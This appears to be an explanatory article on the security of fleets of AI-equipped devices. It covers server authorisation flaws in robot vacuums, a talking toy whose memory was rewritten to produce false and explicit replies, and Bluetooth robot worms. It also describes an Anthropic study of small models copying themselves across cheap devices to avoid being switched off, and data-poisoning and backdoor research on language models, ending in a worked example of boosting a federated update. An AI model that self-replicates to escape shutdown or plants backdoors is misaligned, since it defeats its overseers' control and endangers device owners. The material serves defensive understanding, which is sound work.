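# Security of networked devices that run centrally trained AI, and the move to closed systems and trusted communities

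## How a fleet of centrally trained devices works and where it can be attacked

Many machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, cars and security cameras, now carry an AI model, a large set of numbers (its weights) that turns sensor readings into decisions. The manufacturer trains the model in one place, copies it to every unit and replaces it over the network when a better one is ready. This arrangement is usually called edge AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines edge AI as AI that makes inferences and decisions on or near the device where the data arise, usually with a centrally trained model and often with updates from the cloud. Here, a fleet means all the devices that one manufacturer or operator serves with the same servers, updates and models.

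A weakness in a part that the devices share affects all of them. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum, and DJI's servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 machines in 24 countries. A common response to such risks is to close the system by locking the devices, admitting only vetted participants, or excluding certain suppliers. How much this helps depends on where the attacks enter.

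### An invented fleet of 100,000 robots

Suppose one company has sold 100,000 household robots that walk, open doors, carry cups and fold laundry. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, wants to build that many in four years. Nobody is close yet. In the autumn of 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described pre-orders and tests, and Figure's robots completed 56% of their household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. But the main parts of the loop described below already appear in some maker's product or plans.

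The loop begins in the home, where each robot records what its cameras, microphones and fingertips pick up and uploads part of it. Figure, for example, gave its third model a 10-gigabit-per-second wireless link so that the fleet can upload terabytes for training. The maker decides what the robot records, but the household controls what happens in front of the camera and sometimes whether any data is shared. Someone who wants to corrupt the data could buy a robot and stage scenes for it, or alter its software and upload forgeries. If every home contributes equally, this would affect one part in 100,000 of the collection, whereas breaking into the maker's storage would expose all of it. Even that small share could do harm. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) that a targeted poisoning attack damages the model's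 handling of a few classes of input but leaves its overall performance roughly stable, which makes the attack harder to detect.

To train the model, the maker's engineers then select recordings, label them, mix in other material and adjust the weights until the model does what they want on their tests. The maker and, less visibly, its suppliers control this step. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), another survey, counts everything needed to build and run the system as part of the AI supply chain: data sources, labelling pipelines, weights from elsewhere, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. An attacker needs to compromise only one of these. Some training material doesn't come from homes. Figure trains the walking part of its model in simulation, over thousands of randomised terrains, and the robot then climbs real stairs without further tuning. An attacker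 who wanted to corrupt that skill would target the simulator rather than the recordings from homes.

Once the model passes its tests, the maker signs it. A program computes a short fingerprint of the file, and a secret key turns the fingerprint into a signature. Every robot leaves the factory with the matching public key, which it uses to check the signature against the file it receives. If the two don't match, the robot refuses the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. Signing doesn't test the model's quality, so a model trained on poisoned data also gets a valid signature.

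An intruder who controls only the download server can withhold updates, or offer an old, validly signed version with known holes unless the robots reject older versions. An intruder who can use the signing key can install anything. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that compromised update servers can spread malicious code widely. Makers increase this risk by aiming for fast rollouts. Figure, for example, advertises that it can send new behaviours to "the entire fleet simultaneously". A maker that sends each update to 1,000 robots first and waits a week exposes only 1% of this fleet to a faulty update, if the fault appears within that week.

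The model runs on the robot, outside the company's physical control. Anyone in the household, or anyone who buys a robot second-hand, can try to copy the weights or keys from the hardware, given tools and patience. An attacker needs no tools to present the robot with an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the model misreads it, or a prompt injection, which is text or speech that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker can practise on a robot at home, and because all 100,000 robots run the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

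The robot then reports back. Figure's fleet management system tracks each robot's health, location and operational status in real time, and the invented maker has a similar system. A burglar who could read these reports could learn a good deal about a household's habits. Sending false reports is arguably worse, because they can hide a break-in to a robot's software. If engineers choose new training material partly from reported failures, false reports also influence what the model learns next.

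Commands go the other way, to the robot. The owner can start a chore by phone, and sometimes the maker's staff can take over the robot's body. The *NEO* page of 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, describes a mode in which a company expert remotely supervises tasks the robot doesn't know, during times the owner has scheduled. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, adds that the owner must let the expert in by voice or phone, that light rings at the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected, and that each session improves the base model. Owners can also drive the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

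These are sensible rules, but software has to enforce them. Anyone who takes over an owner's account gets that owner's access, and anyone who fools the server that matches accounts to robots may get every owner's access. The Romo case was a failure of this second kind, but the robots here also have arms.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort failures into three kinds. Confidentiality means that private data stays private, and in this fleet it fails when a stranger watches video from a child's bedroom. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it, and it fails when an attacker floods the maker's servers with traffic and the robots that depend on them stop. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or commands without authority, and it fails when someone changes the model so that a robot drops whatever it is carrying when it sees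 a certain logo.

Once a model moves a machine, loss of integrity has the worst possible consequences of the three failures. A leak is harmful and usually permanent, but the robot still works as before. A robot that stops is mostly safe, unless it is on the stairs or an infirm person depends on it. A robot with an altered model keeps working close to the family, with motors strong enough to lift a full kettle. Loss of integrity can also cause the other two failures, since altered software can send the video out or keep the robot from starting. This ranking reveals little about how often each failure happens. For most households, a stranger watching through the camera may well be the more likely harm, and Azdoufal found that he could open live camera feeds.

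Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity also gets the least attention. Companies lose revenue during outages, so they have a financial reason to protect availability. The research institute RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but there is no equivalent framework for preventing tampering. Banerjee and Aarne are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, but their point about incentives seems to apply to household robots too. A buyer notices when a robot won't start, but has no way of noticing that it will misbehave when it sees a logo nobody has shown it yet.

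*The Age of Integrity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, uses "integrity" in a wider sense, to mean that data are correct from collection to deletion, so honest mistakes count as failures too. It classes most attacks on AI as integrity attacks, including small stickers on a road sign that fool a driving system without anyone altering a file. Signatures protect integrity only in the narrow sense, by showing that the robot is running the model the maker sent. They don't stop the sticker attack, because it works on that unaltered model.

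### Flaws in code and flaws in what a model has learned

The Romo fault looks like an ordinary one, in which a server accepted a token for machines that the token should not have covered. A programmer can add the missing check, test it, and be fairly confident that the fault is fixed.

The robot that drops things when it sees a logo has a different kind of fault, because no programmer wrote the rule. The robot learned it from its training data, where perhaps a few hundred recordings among millions showed a hand opening whenever the logo was in view. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, whereas a trained system picks up patterns from its data, so poisoned examples can bias its behaviour without leaving obvious traces. An engineer who opens the model file finds a very long list of numbers and can't identify any one of them as the rule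 about logos.

For the same reason, testing is a weak remedy. A hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Wingarz and colleagues note that a backdoored model otherwise behaves as intended, so a tester would have to guess the logo to expose the behaviour. Methods for searching the weights directly exist, but Banerjee and Aarne rate them, along with the other defences they survey, as significantly underdeveloped. Repair is also awkward, because the maker must find the bad recordings, train again and retest everything, since new weights may break behaviour that worked before.

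A learned flaw is copied to all 100,000 robots, but so is a bug in ordinary firmware, so copying alone doesn't make the learned flaw worse. Security specialists call a population so alike that one flaw affects all of it a monoculture. Thapa and colleagues make the corresponding point about AI supply chains, where one compromise can create a common risk across otherwise unrelated organizations. Copying helps the defender less when the flaw is learned. A corrected model could reach every robot as quickly as corrected code does, but the maker may not know there is anything to correct.

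### Closed systems and trusted communities

In a closed system, a single party decides what software runs, what connects to the system and who may inspect it. Closed systems take three forms, and a maker can adopt any of them without the others.

The maker can lock the device so that a robot starts only software and models signed by the maker, and the owner can neither replace nor inspect them. It can restrict the network or the service so that the robots connect only to the maker's servers, and the servers accept connections only from the maker's own robots and app. Or it can restrict membership by requiring people, firms and machines to pass a check before they take part. The check might be a certificate for a repairer, or attestation for a robot, which is a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running.

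A closed system is different from a "closed model", which usually means a model whose weights the developer doesn't publish. A maker could put a public model in a robot that nobody may open, or keep a model's weights secret but let any program on the home network give the robot orders. Weights are also harder to keep secret on customers' devices. A chatbot company can hold its weights in a guarded building, but this maker has shipped 100,000 copies to strangers' homes, and each copy is only as secret as the hardware around it allows.

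A trusted community is a group whose members deal mainly with one another and follow rules for admitting and expelling members. In this fleet, restricted membership limits the community to the maker, its certified repairers, its data suppliers and the robots that pass attestation.

In security, calling something "trusted" means only that somebody relies on it, so if it fails, the protection fails too. One definition of trust from NIST, the US standards institute, is a belief that an entity meets certain expectations and can therefore be relied upon, and that belief can be wrong. Something is trustworthy if it deserves the reliance or, in one of the definitions under NIST's *trustworthiness* entry, is "worthy of being trusted to fulfill whatever critical requirements may be needed".

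The signing key in this fleet is trusted because every robot installs whatever is signed with it. Whether it is trustworthy depends on who can reach it, how many people must agree before anyone uses it, and whether an outsider could discover misuse. Likewise, admitting a repairer as a member makes her trusted but doesn't change how carefully she guards her password. Schneier on Security's *Trusted and Trustworthy AI* calls for both properties because networked units of this sort become a robot "only in aggregate", so it matters a great deal who controls the aggregate.

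The table pairs each step of the loop with an attack and a defence. Several of the defences are standard advice of the kind Sen and Dasgupta collect. The last draws on what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, which means deliberately giving a system little authority and few connections, and limiting how far damage can spread.

| Step | Who holds control | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
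| Robots collect data | Household (the scene) and maker (the recording) | Staged or forged recordings | Records of where data came from; a cap on any one home's share |
| Maker trains the model | Maker and its suppliers | Backdoor planted through data or a borrowed model | Audits of data and suppliers; examination of the model before release |
| Maker signs and sends it | Whoever can use the signing key | Malicious update to every robot | Several approvals for each signature; release in stages |
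| Robot runs the model | Household (the hardware) and maker (the model) | Altered inputs; keys or weights copied from a unit | Training on altered inputs; protected key storage |
| Robot reports back | Maker | Eavesdropping; false reports | Encryption; attestation |
| Robot accepts commands | Owner and maker's staff | Stolen token, or one that opens too many robots | A check for each robot; owner's consent; tight limits on remote commands |

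## Taking over many devices through the maker's servers or from one device to the next

When the owner of one of the 100,000 hypothetical robots taps "start the laundry" on a phone, the app usually sends the request to the maker's server, which passes it to the robot. Home routers block most connections from outside, so the robot opens a connection to the server and keeps it open to receive commands.

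Before that happens, the server should make two checks. The first, authentication, establishes who is asking. The app presents a token, a long string that the server issued when the owner logged in, and the server confirms that it is genuine. In the second, authorisation, the server looks up whether this owner may command this robot.

A server that skips the authorisation check can look secure, because it rejects anyone without a valid token and works normally for honest owners, whose apps request only their own robots. But if the owner of robot 40,217 sends a genuine token with a request for the camera of robot 40,218, the server checks only that the token is genuine and returns the other owner's video. The same token works for every other robot in the fleet. Routine testing tends to miss this flaw because testers also mostly request their own machines.

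### One credential, many vacuum cleaners

Azdoufal found this fault in the DJI Romo by accident. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant made by Anthropic, to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The token he extracted was genuine and his own, and the only fault was in what the servers allowed him to do with it.

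Popular Science reported that, besides the camera feeds, Azdoufal could switch on the robots' microphones, read their maps and status data, and tell roughly where they were from their internet addresses. According to Malwarebytes, he needed only the 14-digit serial number of a journalist's Romo to see from another country that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and to produce an accurate map of the house.

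Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI. The company told Popular Science that it had already found the flaw in an internal review in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February 2026. Owners didn't have to do anything. DJI promised further security improvements, without naming any.

The American appliance maker SharkNinja gave each of its connected Shark vacuums its own digital certificate, a file that identifies the vacuum to the Amazon cloud service through which the vacuums communicate. Authentication worked here too, but the permissions attached to the certificates were far too broad, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region (a group of data centres that serves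 one part of the world).

A researcher who goes by tokay0 found the flaw and tested it on two vacuums he had bought. He took control of the second one remotely and, on models with the necessary hardware, reached its live camera, its stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In a day of monitoring a single region, he also counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature. These figures suggest how many devices the flaw might have affected, but he didn't take over those machines. SharkNinja says it "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 lists it as patched on 20 July 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

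When a US ban cites cases of this kind, it is relevant that they involve both a Chinese maker, DJI, and an American one, SharkNinja. Both companies could fix the fault centrally because it was in their own servers or cloud settings. The one real advantage of a server flaw for the defender is that the maker can protect even owners who never install updates.

### Rewriting a toy's memory

Eiliko is a palm-sized talking robot from a range that the Chinese maker Energize Lab sells for $60 to $200. Azdoufal and his wife bought one in Japan in the summer of 2026. When he looked at the app, he found no protection, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could access 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently the whole active fleet.

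To test this, Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. Hollister had asked the toy whether it passed on what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." A language model generates replies that fit the conversation and normally cannot inspect the servers that store it, so the toy's answer was not evidence that the conversation was private.

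The service had also used the conversations to build profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 profiles of children in the United States. The profiles contained names, ages, birthdays, relationships and judgements about personality. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as isolated and slow to trust her family, which is the kind of information a fraudster would want. TechSpot reports that Azdoufal also searched the conversations for "suicide" and found people asking about death.

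Photographs of children and short sound recordings were stored at public web addresses that did not even require authentication. Clubic notes that under the company's privacy policy, the recordings, which went to partners such as Alibaba Cloud, should have been deleted after processing.

Azdoufal could also change what the service stored, which can affect the AI's replies. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so to make it seem to remember someone, a service typically keeps notes from earlier conversations as text. When the user speaks, the service combines the maker's instructions for the character's behavior, some of the notes and the user's latest words, and the model generates a reply to all of it. Editing the notes or the instructions changes the replies but not the model, so an engineer who compared the model file with the original would find no difference.

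After Azdoufal changed the memory of Hollister's robot and how its model responded, the toy called Hollister "Martha" and said that his parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat. When Hollister cited a teacher, the toy said the teacher was wrong. The effect resembles prompt injection, but Azdoufal could write instructions directly where the service stored its own instead of having to insert them through speech.

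The altered toy kept some safeguards. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it answered that it was still learning about the subject. Those answers may have come from the model's training or from a separate filter that Azdoufal hadn't changed. The protection was limited, because in a later test he asked Hollister to reconnect the toy to the internet, and it then produced sexually explicit, coercive commands. A safeguard designed for a child who asks a dangerous question may well fail against somebody who can rewrite the toy's instructions.

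Azdoufal believes an attacker could have changed the whole fleet at once in the same way. He demonstrated the change on only one robot, with its owner's cooperation, so his claim about the fleet is an inference, though a reasonable one given how much he could reach. He also submitted the flaws to an official register, and the review found problems with access control and software updates, according to Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026). The Verge tried for more than a month to get a substantive answer from Energize Lab and didn't get one, so owners couldn't tell whether the company had fixed anything.

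### From one robot to the next

An attacker can also get in through a nearby robot instead of the maker's servers. A new robot doesn't have the household's Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone often sends it over Bluetooth. This setup channel is hard to protect because the robot has to accept messages from a phone it has never connected to, and it may not yet have a record of an owner.

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots and robot dogs, has had security problems of this kind twice. In September 2025, researchers published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth setup of several of its models. The robots shared a built-in encryption key, so anyone who learned it from one robot had it for the others, and an attacker who controlled one robot could use it to attack others nearby. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported the flaws just before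 a robotics conference in Seoul, where Víctor Mayoral-Vilches planned to present a paper, written with Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, on humanoid robots as a means of attack.

Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack that gave him full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range, with no pairing and no password. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Each robot now had its own secret key, but one of Unitree's cloud services never checked ownership, so anybody with a Unitree account could log in and obtain the key to somebody else's robot. The Romo had the same fault, except that it exposed video feeds instead of keys. Together with other bugs, these weaknesses gave Laflamme control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

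Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server in July, before Laflamme published, and the change took effect for every robot immediately. On 1 September the company released new firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't tested it. The firmware helps only the robots that install it. Laflamme praised the company's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards for the work, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

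Laflamme calls UniBLEed "wormable", after the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. For a flaw to be wormable, a robot that has been taken over must be able to run the attacker's program and reach other robots with the same flaw, without anyone having to approve anything. Two G1s in the same room meet these conditions because each has a Bluetooth radio that can send as well as receive, and both run the same software. Laflamme tested only two robots in one room, so the evidence does not show whether the attack would spread further.

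Whether such a worm would spread widely depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected robot infects before somebody cleans it. If the average is 1.5, one infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round of spread alone. If the average is 0.5, one infection leads to only one more in total, on average, and the outbreak dies out. Bluetooth usually reaches some tens of metres at most, so household robots in detached houses would rarely infect each other. The worm would spread more easily in a warehouse, and a repair shop might be even worse, because robots arrive from many places, stand side by side for a few days and are then sent back.

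Not every local flaw lets an attack spread like this. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, had a control page that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open without logging in. They could then watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, listed no fix when it published its advisory. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s account of the advisory mentions no way for one Vision 60 to infect another.

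Attackers rarely need to touch a device. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, assessed 1,134 published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It found that attackers could exploit 79.1% of the flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required contact with the hardware. Researchers look harder for remote flaws than for others, so the true proportion may be lower.

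### Worms on cheap gadgets

Azdoufal, tokay0 and Laflamme were demonstrating possible attacks. Known criminal attacks on household devices have mostly been cruder, and the criminals have mostly wanted the devices' internet connections. In 2016 the makers of Mirai built a botnet from routers and cameras. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Mirai scanned the internet and tried default passwords. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, its operators aimed a flood of traffic at Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites, knocking Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue.

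Kimwolf, a more recent botnet, infected over two million devices, most of them boxes that connect a television to the internet. According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, some of these boxes shipped with an open debugging port that let outsiders connect without a proper check. Criminals then used these boxes to relay their own traffic, while the owners could still watch television.

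A conventional worm works only on the kinds of device its programmer prepared it for. AI could loosen that limit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encountered, and it spread across a laboratory network that included household-type devices. The worm ran its models on the machines it had taken over, which left open whether a worm could spread through gadgets alone, without powerful computers to run the models.

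William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be months away from copying themselves across smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They break replication into five steps, which Volný lists as finding a target, gaining the right to run code there, transferring the model's weights and supporting software, getting the model running on the new device, and starting again from there. Their experiments tested parts of this sequence separately.

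One experiment tested whether a small model could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, from small Jetson Nano boards to data-centre chips. Volný reports that the success rate for setup rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation of the model passed its notes to the next. This result most clearly separates an AI worm from an ordinary one, because the attack could improve as it spread without a programmer's help.

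In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. They split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion weights, across fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds. At the speeds they measured, setting up the next host would take 71 to 150 hours with this model and 28 to 51 hours with the smaller Qwen, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A conventional worm can do this within seconds.

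The researchers tested the spread itself on eight simulated Android devices whose debugging ports accepted commands from anyone. A model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up over a terabyte, too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. Tom's Hardware rightly concludes that no small model has yet copied itself across consumer hardware. Models small enough to fit on such devices make too many mistakes to complete the whole sequence.

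Anthropic concedes much of this. The company treats its result as an upper bound on real-world success because breaking in was trivial in the test, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the admission in the study that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

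Zhou and Freeman nevertheless expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability and so measures any particular skill only indirectly. A more capable model would also still have to run on a $55 box.

Even if each infection is slow, the worm could spread quickly because infected devices would work in parallel. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of model time, but that work would be shared among a growing number of devices. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator's numbers to double within days. If they doubled every three days, one infected device would become about two million after 21 doublings, or nine weeks. This assumes that vulnerable devices never run short and that nobody cleans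 any up, so the real spread would probably be slower. Moving files of several gigabytes between devices would also create a lot of conspicuous traffic.

The operator would gain little computing power. A fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model, at fifteen boxes per copy. Anthropic estimates that their combined output would roughly equal that of 40 H100s, Nvidia processors that data centres use by the thousand. The company worries more that nobody could switch such a network off, because it would have no central server. Defenders would still have some ways to fight it. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% where nobody notified the customer.

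Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the study. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget he would have started to worry around mid-2027, not much later than Anthropic's date.

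Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, probably has the most accurate view. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but that each new kind took human work. AI could do that work, making attacks cheaper, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. In his view, the attacks would be familiar. If so, device makers already know most of what they need to do, starting with closing the debugging port before a device ships.

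### Checks, keys and pairing

To prevent takeovers through the maker's server, the server has to check every request against a list of the robots the account may command, and refuse requests for any other robot. The check has to cover stored data as well as commands. It should have protected the stored conversations and the memory in the Eiliko case, and the robot's secret key in UniBLEed. The list also has to be updated when a robot changes hands, or the previous owner can still see into the new owner's home.

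A maker can test for the fault cheaply by setting up two robots under separate accounts and trying every function of the second robot from the first account. This is close to what tokay0 did with his own two vacuums, and such a test would very likely have exposed the Romo fault before DJI sold any units.

Each robot should also have its own key, which the maker creates at the factory and stores in protected hardware. Somebody who takes a robot apart and extracts its key then gains access to that robot only. The Shark case shows that this protection works only if the server limits each key to its own device. If a key has permission to command every robot in the region, an attacker who extracts it can control them all, just as with a shared key.

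Authenticated pairing protects the setup channel. Before the robot accepts any settings, the person holding the phone has to prove a right to configure it, for instance by entering a code printed inside the battery cover. The code has to be different for every unit, since a code common to all of them would soon be on the internet. After setup, the robot should ignore further setup messages until somebody presses a physical reset button. A hijacked robot across the room can send as many Bluetooth messages as it likes, but it can't read the code or press the button. (A humanoid with good hands might, one day, but that would at least be conspicuous.)

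Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255 flaws it classed as specific to robots (about 50%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes.

The per-device check runs on the maker's server, so an intruder who controls that server can turn the check off. To guard against this, the owner's phone can sign each command with a key that the server never holds, and the robot can verify the signature itself. The server then relays commands but can't forge them. This makes the product less convenient, because an owner who loses the phone has to pair the robot again in person, and the maker's remote experts need separate permission from the owner before they can help.

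## Corrupting the model through the data and updates that devices send back

The checks described so far keep strangers away from other people's robots, but they don't stop an attacker who buys a robot, pairs it properly and shows it bad examples. The maker wants data from that robot and will later sign whatever model the training produces.

Suppose one of the 100,000 robots drops a cup. It uploads a recording of the moments before, software flags the clip as a failure, a person labels what the hand should have done, and the clip joins the next training set. The maker already has millions of clips of robots carrying cups safely, so it would probably keep few of those and nearly all of the failures. This is sensible, but it lets someone who stages failures in one home contribute more than 1/100,000 of the training data.

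Automatic processing can further increase the share of poisoned data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes an attack on a language-model defence that expands submitted examples of attacks into synthetic training data. If the defence turns 300 examples into 1,000, each becomes about 3.33 training samples on average, so 18 poisoned submissions can produce up to 1% of a 6,000-sample training set. A robot maker that builds several simulated failures from each real one would multiply forged failures in the same way.

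### Making a model worse and planting a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some attackers want the model to do worse at everything, so they might label cups as plates and doors as walls to make the robots make more mistakes. Wingarz and colleagues class this as an attack on availability. It can be hard to spot. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a developer whose poisoned model scores 80% may never learn that clean data would have given 85%. Even that small drop might be enough to motivate a rival company to attack.

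A backdoor, such as the one that makes a robot drop things when it sees a logo, does not affect the model's general accuracy. To plant one, the attacker has to teach the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise, usually by mixing examples that contain the trigger with ordinary ones.

If a backdoor's trigger is a normal feature of the scene, the attacker doesn't have to be present or alter anything to set it off. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this a semantic backdoor and give the hypothetical example of cars that read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every car with the model would make the same mistake. Their experiments used small photographs and Reddit posts.

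Wingarz and colleagues note that a model can recover once the poisoning stops, so the attacker has to keep poisoning the data until the later stages of training. An attacker can do this easily when the fleet sends in new recordings every week.

### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to express the amount of bad data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger data sets were harder to corrupt. An attacker might manage to supply 0.1% of a small data set, but 0.1% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that, in the models it tested, the number of malicious documents needed stayed roughly constant as the training data grew.

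Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

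The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights. The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable decline in quality, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

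The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the team mixed them with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other work on language models, where a small number of poisoned samples, often under 1% of the data, determines the outcome.

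Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that normally follows, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

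In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses text from the public web. The backdoor survived when they then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, took the attacker's chosen action at least once for 92.7% of requests that contained an everyday trigger. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was only 10.5% even in the largest agent. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed the same.

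These agents needed far more poison than the gibberish models. Hu and colleagues used 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. So a few hundred documents may be enough to plant something, but the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. The rise with model size is more worrying, because makers keep moving to larger models.

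Neither study used a robot or a driving model, and a clip of a hand letting go of a cup is quite different from a web page. If a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for robots too, a large fleet gives less protection than it seems to. At ten staged scenes a day, one household could record 250 in less than a month. With a limit of ten clips per home, the attacker would still need only 25 homes.

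### Training on the devices

A maker can avoid collecting the recordings by using federated learning. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, Google uses this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. A household robot probably couldn't train a large model from scratch. It could more plausibly use a hybrid arrangement that Wingarz and colleagues describe, in which the maker trains the model centrally and the devices then fine-tune it on private data.

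In each round, the server picks some devices at random and sends them the current model. Each device trains its copy on local data, subtracts the old weights from the new ones and returns the difference. The server averages the differences, adds the result to the model and begins again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the rule like this:

G(new) = G + (η / n) × Σ (Lᵢ − G)

G is the current model, Lᵢ is the model that device i has trained, and the sum runs over the devices in that round. There are n devices in total, and η sets how far the model moves each time. If all devices take part and η is 1, the new model is the average of the devices' models.

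Real models have millions or billions of weights, but one weight is enough to show the weakness. Suppose its value is 2, 100 devices send changes, and η is 1. If every device reports a change of 0.01, the value becomes 2.01. Suppose instead that one device belongs to an attacker who wants the value to be 5. The attacker needs to raise it by 3 and knows that the server will divide by 100, so the device reports a change of 300. The other 99 changes add up to 0.99, so the total is 300.99, the average is 3.0099, and the new value is about 5.01.

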